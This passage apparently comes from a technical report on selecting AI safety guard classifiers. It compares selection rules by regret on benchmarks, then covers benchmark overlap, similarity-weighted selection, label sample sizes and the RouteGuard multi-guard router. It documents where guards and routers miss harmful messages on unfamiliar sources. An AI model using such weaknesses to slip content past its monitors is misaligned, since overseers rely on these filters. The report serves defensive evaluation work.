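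The next table shows the test results for the average-score rule, using the seven older guard models and six prompt benchmarks in the study by Choi and colleagues. They didn't test any selection rules, so all the regrets are calculated from their published F1 scores. The last two columns show the results without WildGuard.

| Held-out benchmark | Highest average on the other five | Regret | Highest average without WildGuard | Regret |
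|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | WildGuard | 1.8 | Llama Guard 3 | 18.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | WildGuard | 7.2 | Llama Guard 3 | 0.1 |
| XSTest | WildGuard | 0 | Llama Guard 3 | 0.7 |
| HarmBench | WildGuard | 0.2 | Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 28.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | 0.4 | Llama Guard 3 | 4.8 |
| WildGuardTest | WildGuard | 0 | Llama Guard 3 | 1.5 |
| *Mean* | | 1.6 | | 9.1 |

With all seven guards, the average-score rule has a mean regret of 1.6 points, compared with 9.7 for choosing by one benchmark. But the rule picks WildGuard every time, so this result mostly shows that the pool contains a guard that does well across benchmarks. Without WildGuard, the rule's mean regret is 9.1 points, barely below the 9.4 for a random pick.

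WildGuard would still have the highest average in every round if the averages excluded WildGuardTest, which its developers also made.

The same test can compare the other rules that need only published scores. For the shortlists, the test assumes the deployer can find out which shortlisted guard does best on the target.

| Rule (mean regret in F1 points) | Prompts, 7 guards | Prompts, without WildGuard | Responses, 11 guards |
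|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 10.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Leader of one benchmark | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Highest average | 1.6 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 1.6 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| Best of the top two by average | 0.4 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Best of the top three by average | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

On prompts, the average and worst-case rules choose the same guard in every round. On responses, the worst-case rule always picks MD-Judge, while the average rule picks WildGuard four times out of five. The two rules' mean regrets differ by only 0.3 points, so these scores give little reason to prefer one rule over the other.

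A shortlist of two can fail if both guards have the same weakness. Without WildGuard, the top two on the benchmarks other than ToxicChat are Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 2, and both do badly there. Adding the third-placed guard, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, cuts the regret on ToxicChat from 18.8 points to 2.3. Two guards picked at random from this pool would have a mean regret of 4.5 points, compared with 7.9 for the top two.

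The 7.9 figure depends on a near tie, though. When HarmBench is the held-out benchmark, Llama Guard 3 misses second place by an average of 0.1 points. If it had been shortlisted, the mean would have been 4.3. The result for three guards is more encouraging, at 0.8 points compared with 2.2 for a random three. A deployer who can test only two or three guards should probably include more than one developer's models.

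The average-score rule has the same weakness on specialised material as choosing by a single public benchmark. It picks WildGuard for classifying responses, and that choice has a regret of 9.8 points on responses about finance, medicine and law.

### Overlapping benchmarks

A common objection to averaging benchmark scores is that it can count the same evidence twice. If two benchmarks contain similar prompts with similar labels, a guard that classifies those prompts well gets credit for them in both scores.

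*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tests how much duplicated benchmarks change a ranking of models. It adds four copies of each of eight benchmarks to a large collection, some with exact descriptions and others with paraphrased ones, and then ranks the models again. When the ranking uses a plain average of scores, models move by a mean of 5.9 places, and one moves by 127. Weights that treat known copies as one benchmark reduce the mean movement to 0.15 places, and using those weights from the start of the calculation eliminates all movement.

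Real benchmarks are seldom exact copies, so a deployer has to judge which ones belong together. *Balance of Benchmarks* also tests weighting by source family, under which models move by about 1 place on average. That is much better than with a plain average, although one model still moves by 51 places.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that tasks in a benchmark average don't need equal weight the way voters in an election do. The deployer can average related benchmarks first, then average the groups. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which are closely related, would then count as one response benchmark. For the 11 guards above, this raises WildGuard's lead over MD-Judge from 0.6 points to 1.2 and leaves the winner unchanged.

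A deployer can also check how much double counting would change the choice. Among the seven guards compared on prompts, the OpenAI Moderation benchmark would have to be counted six times before Llama Guard 3 overtook WildGuard. Without WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 leads, but counting ToxicChat three times would put Aegis-Guard-Permissive first. Double counting is therefore a much more serious problem when the leading guards have close scores.

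Overlap between benchmarks can also make a held-out test too easy. If the deployer holds out Aegis 2.0 but keeps the first version of Aegis among the selection benchmarks, the choice is still based partly on a benchmark very similar to the target. The deployer should hold out related benchmarks together.

### Weighting benchmarks by similarity

Kwon and colleagues' Expected Source Regret (ESR), published in October 2026, starts from regret instead of from scores. A source task is one for which the deployer already has every model's score. For each model, the method calculates the regret of choosing it on every source task, averages those regrets, and picks the model with the lowest average:

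ESR of a model = average over source tasks of (best score on the task − the model's score on the task)

Choosing the model with the lowest ESR always gives the same result as choosing the one with the highest average score. A model's ESR is the average of the best scores on each task minus the model's own average, and the average of the best scores is the same for every model. In the guard example, the best scores on the six prompt benchmarks average 85.8 and WildGuard's scores average 84.2, so its ESR is 1.6 points. No other guard has a lower ESR, because none has a higher average.

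The target-weighted version, TC-ESR, gives more weight to source tasks that resemble the target. It uses only written task descriptions and class names, so the user needs no images from the target.

A language model first sorts the tasks into seven visual domains, such as medical or satellite images. Each source task then receives up to three similarity scores. The domain score is 1 if the source and target are in the same domain and 0 otherwise. The label score is the average closeness between each class name and its nearest match in the other task, taken in both directions. The third score compares how finely the two tasks divide their subject. A task that distinguishes breeds of dog, for instance, has class names closer in meaning than one that distinguishes dogs from aeroplanes. The method omits this score when the target's classes are numbers or levels of severity.

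The average of these scores is the similarity S, which the method converts into a weight:

weight of a source task = exp(S / λ) / sum of exp(S / λ) over all source tasks

The number λ controls how strongly the weights favour similar tasks. If two tasks have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first gets about 55 times as much weight as the second when λ is 0.1, but only 1.8 times as much when λ is 0.7. To set λ, the method treats each source task except ImageNet as the target in turn and picks whichever of eight values gives the lowest normalised regret. It then chooses the model with the lowest weighted average regret.

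Kwon and colleagues tested both versions by holding out each of their 22 image tasks in turn. The last row of the table shows the single model that did best across all the targets, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Method | Mean regret, 22 targets | Mean regret without retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet leader | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| ESR (highest average) | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| TC-ESR | 4.7 | 4.8 |
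| Best single model in hindsight | 5.5 | 4.8 |

TC-ESR had lower regret than ESR on 15 targets, higher regret on four and the same on three. But about 70% of its average advantage came from the retinal scans. There, TC-ESR gave more than 99.99% of the weight to a set of tissue slides, the only other task that used medical images, and this cut the regret from 20.6 points to 2.2. When the team removed the tissue slides, the regret returned to 20.6.

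Similarity can also mislead. On a set of house numbers photographed from the street, TC-ESR lost 17.5 points, while ESR picked the best model.

The regret depends heavily on how the method measures and uses similarity. Using only the most similar source task gave a mean regret of 6.4 points, and averaging a few of the most similar tasks gave 9.3. Leaving out the score for how finely the tasks divide their subject gave 8.2. All three variants did worse than weighting every task equally.

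Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for small sets of datasets that would rank models in the same order as a full collection, and also found that good descriptions mattered. In a simulation, choosing datasets as different from each other as possible reduced the error in the models' ranks by 47% when the descriptions captured what drove the rankings, but by 6% when the descriptions were broken. On real data for recommender systems, no method was consistently better than choosing datasets at random.

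Here too, a better overall ranking could come with a worse first choice. On 57 language tasks, choosing diverse datasets raised the average Spearman correlation with the full ranking from 0.93 to 0.96, but the average reciprocal rank, which measures how well the chosen datasets identify the top model, fell from 0.64 to 0.44.

There appears to be no published test of TC-ESR on safety classifiers. Its similarity scores would need to change, because text has no visual domain and most guard benchmarks have only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe". A version for guards could compare the benchmarks' harm policies, kinds of input and share of harmful items. It would also have far fewer source tasks to learn from than the 22 in the original test.

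A deployer can still leave out benchmarks that measure something other than what the guard has to detect. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter language model as a judge, with one fixed instruction to say whether a request was harmful or unsafe. Its AUC was 0.84 on XSTest but 0.43 and 0.18 on two tests of compliance with rules, where chance is 0.5. The instruction did not tell the model to check whether a rule had been broken. A company that needs a guard to enforce rules would learn very little from a high score on XSTest.

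### Testing on the deployer's own traffic

Testing guards on a labelled sample of real messages avoids having to judge similarity. It requires only that future traffic resemble the sample and that the labels follow the deployer's policy. The company in the opening example has no such data before launch, but afterwards it can run two or three shortlisted guards on the same messages and compare the labels they assign.

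The number of labels needed depends on how often exactly one of two guards is right. If this happens on a share d of the items and the true difference in accuracy is δ, a test with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level needs about:

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two guards takes about 620 items (7.84 × 0.1975 / 0.0025) if exactly one guard is right on 20% of items. On average, only the first guard would be right on about 78 of the 620, and only the second on about 46. The other 496 don't help to tell the guards apart.

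| Share of items on which only one guard is right | Items to detect a 5-point difference | Items to detect a 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 620 | 3,900 |
| 40% | 1,200 | 7,800 |

If the true difference between two guards is 2 points, a sample of 620 will often fail to show which is better, but choosing the worse one loses only 2 points of accuracy. The formula also assumes independent items, so the deployer should avoid taking many messages from the same user or conversation.

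#### When harmful messages are rare

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between guards when harmful messages are rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 620 will contain about six harmful ones, so a comparison of accuracy will depend almost entirely on false alarms. Detecting a 5-point difference between two guards' miss rates takes about 620 harmful messages if the guards disagree on 20% of them. Finding that many by random sampling would mean labelling about 62,000 messages, which would take more than 500 hours at 30 seconds each.

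The deployer can instead sample more heavily from messages that are likely to be informative. When comparing two guards, these are again the messages that only one of them flags.

Suppose that out of a million messages, guard A alone flags 30,000 and guard B alone flags 10,000. The deployer labels a random 300 from each group.

| | Only A flags | Only B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the group | 30,000 | 10,000 |
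| Messages labelled | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful messages found | 12 | 15 |
| Messages that each label represents | 100 | 33.3 |
| Estimated harmful messages in the group | 1,200 | 500 |
| Estimated benign messages in the group | 28,800 | 9,500 |

After each label is weighted by the number of messages it represents, A catches about 700 more harmful messages than B and raises 19,300 more false alarms. B catches more in the raw counts, 15 to 12, but each label in A's group represents three times as many messages as a label in B's. By the cost formula, A is the better choice if a miss is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

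The estimate of 700 has a 95% interval from about zero to 1,400, so the deployer may need more labels before deciding. Sampling only the disagreements also can't show how much harm both guards miss. To estimate that, the deployer needs a separate sample of messages that neither guard flags. When harm is rare, even several hundred of these may contain only one or two harmful messages.

### Using several guards instead of one

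If different guards are best at different kinds of harm, a deployer may do better by combining them. The simplest way is to block a message if any guard flags it. This can only reduce misses, but it also blocks every harmless message that even one guard wrongly flags.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* introduced RouteGuard in May 2026. RouteGuard sends each message only to the guards that seem relevant. Its five guards, called experts, cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. Each expert is a version of the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to recognise harms in its own area and ignore the rest. A separate model, the router, first picks the experts that should check the message. The message counts as safe if the router picks no experts or if none of those it picks finds a violation.

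The researchers trained and tested the system on GuardZoo, their relabelled collection of nine datasets. Three language models checked the labels, and people decided the 38% of items on which the models disagreed. More than a third of the unsafe items belong to several harm categories, so one message may need several experts. The researchers kept ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation items out of training to test how well the system handled unfamiliar sources.

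The table compares two versions of RouteGuard with single guards trained on the same data. The category score is an F1 for naming the types of harm in unsafe items.

| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Category score, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 91.5 | 66.3 | 53.0 |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 91.5 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
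| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 46.4 |

For a deployer who only needs to block or allow messages, RouteGuard beats the best single guard by just 0.1 points on familiar sources and 0.2 on held-out ones. Its advantage is much larger when the deployer also needs to know the type of harm, for example to send self-harm messages and cyberattacks to different teams.

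RouteGuard could still help someone who has to choose using familiar data. Among the four single guards, they would pick Qwen3Guard 4B for its narrow lead and lose 19.7 points on the held-out sources. If the 8B version of RouteGuard were also an option, it would rank first on both the familiar data and the held-out sources. This is one comparison by RouteGuard's developers, and the leads on familiar data are too small to be strong evidence.

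The extra computation depends on the share of messages that are suspicious. The largest version can use 11 billion parameters on one message, 8 billion in the router and 3 billion in the five experts. Messages classified as safe by the router use only the router, so mostly harmless traffic should need about as much computation as it would with a single 8-billion-parameter guard. Suspicious messages take longer because they pass through two stages. The paper does not report delay or running cost.

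Training the system also takes more labelled data. The researchers used about 20,600 labelled items, far more than the 620 in the local test above. To cover a new kind of harm, a deployer would have to train another expert and then update the router. The researchers did this with a fifth of the data from all the areas, and this approach preserved the system's performance better than repeatedly retraining a single guard.

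The router also introduces errors of its own. The experts can correct its false alarms, but if it classifies a harmful message as safe, the message never reaches them. With the same experts and a simpler router that copies the routes of the most similar training messages, F1 fell to 71.5 on familiar sources and 29.5 on held-out ones. A deployer who combines guards still has to choose a router, and one that works well on one benchmark may fail on another.
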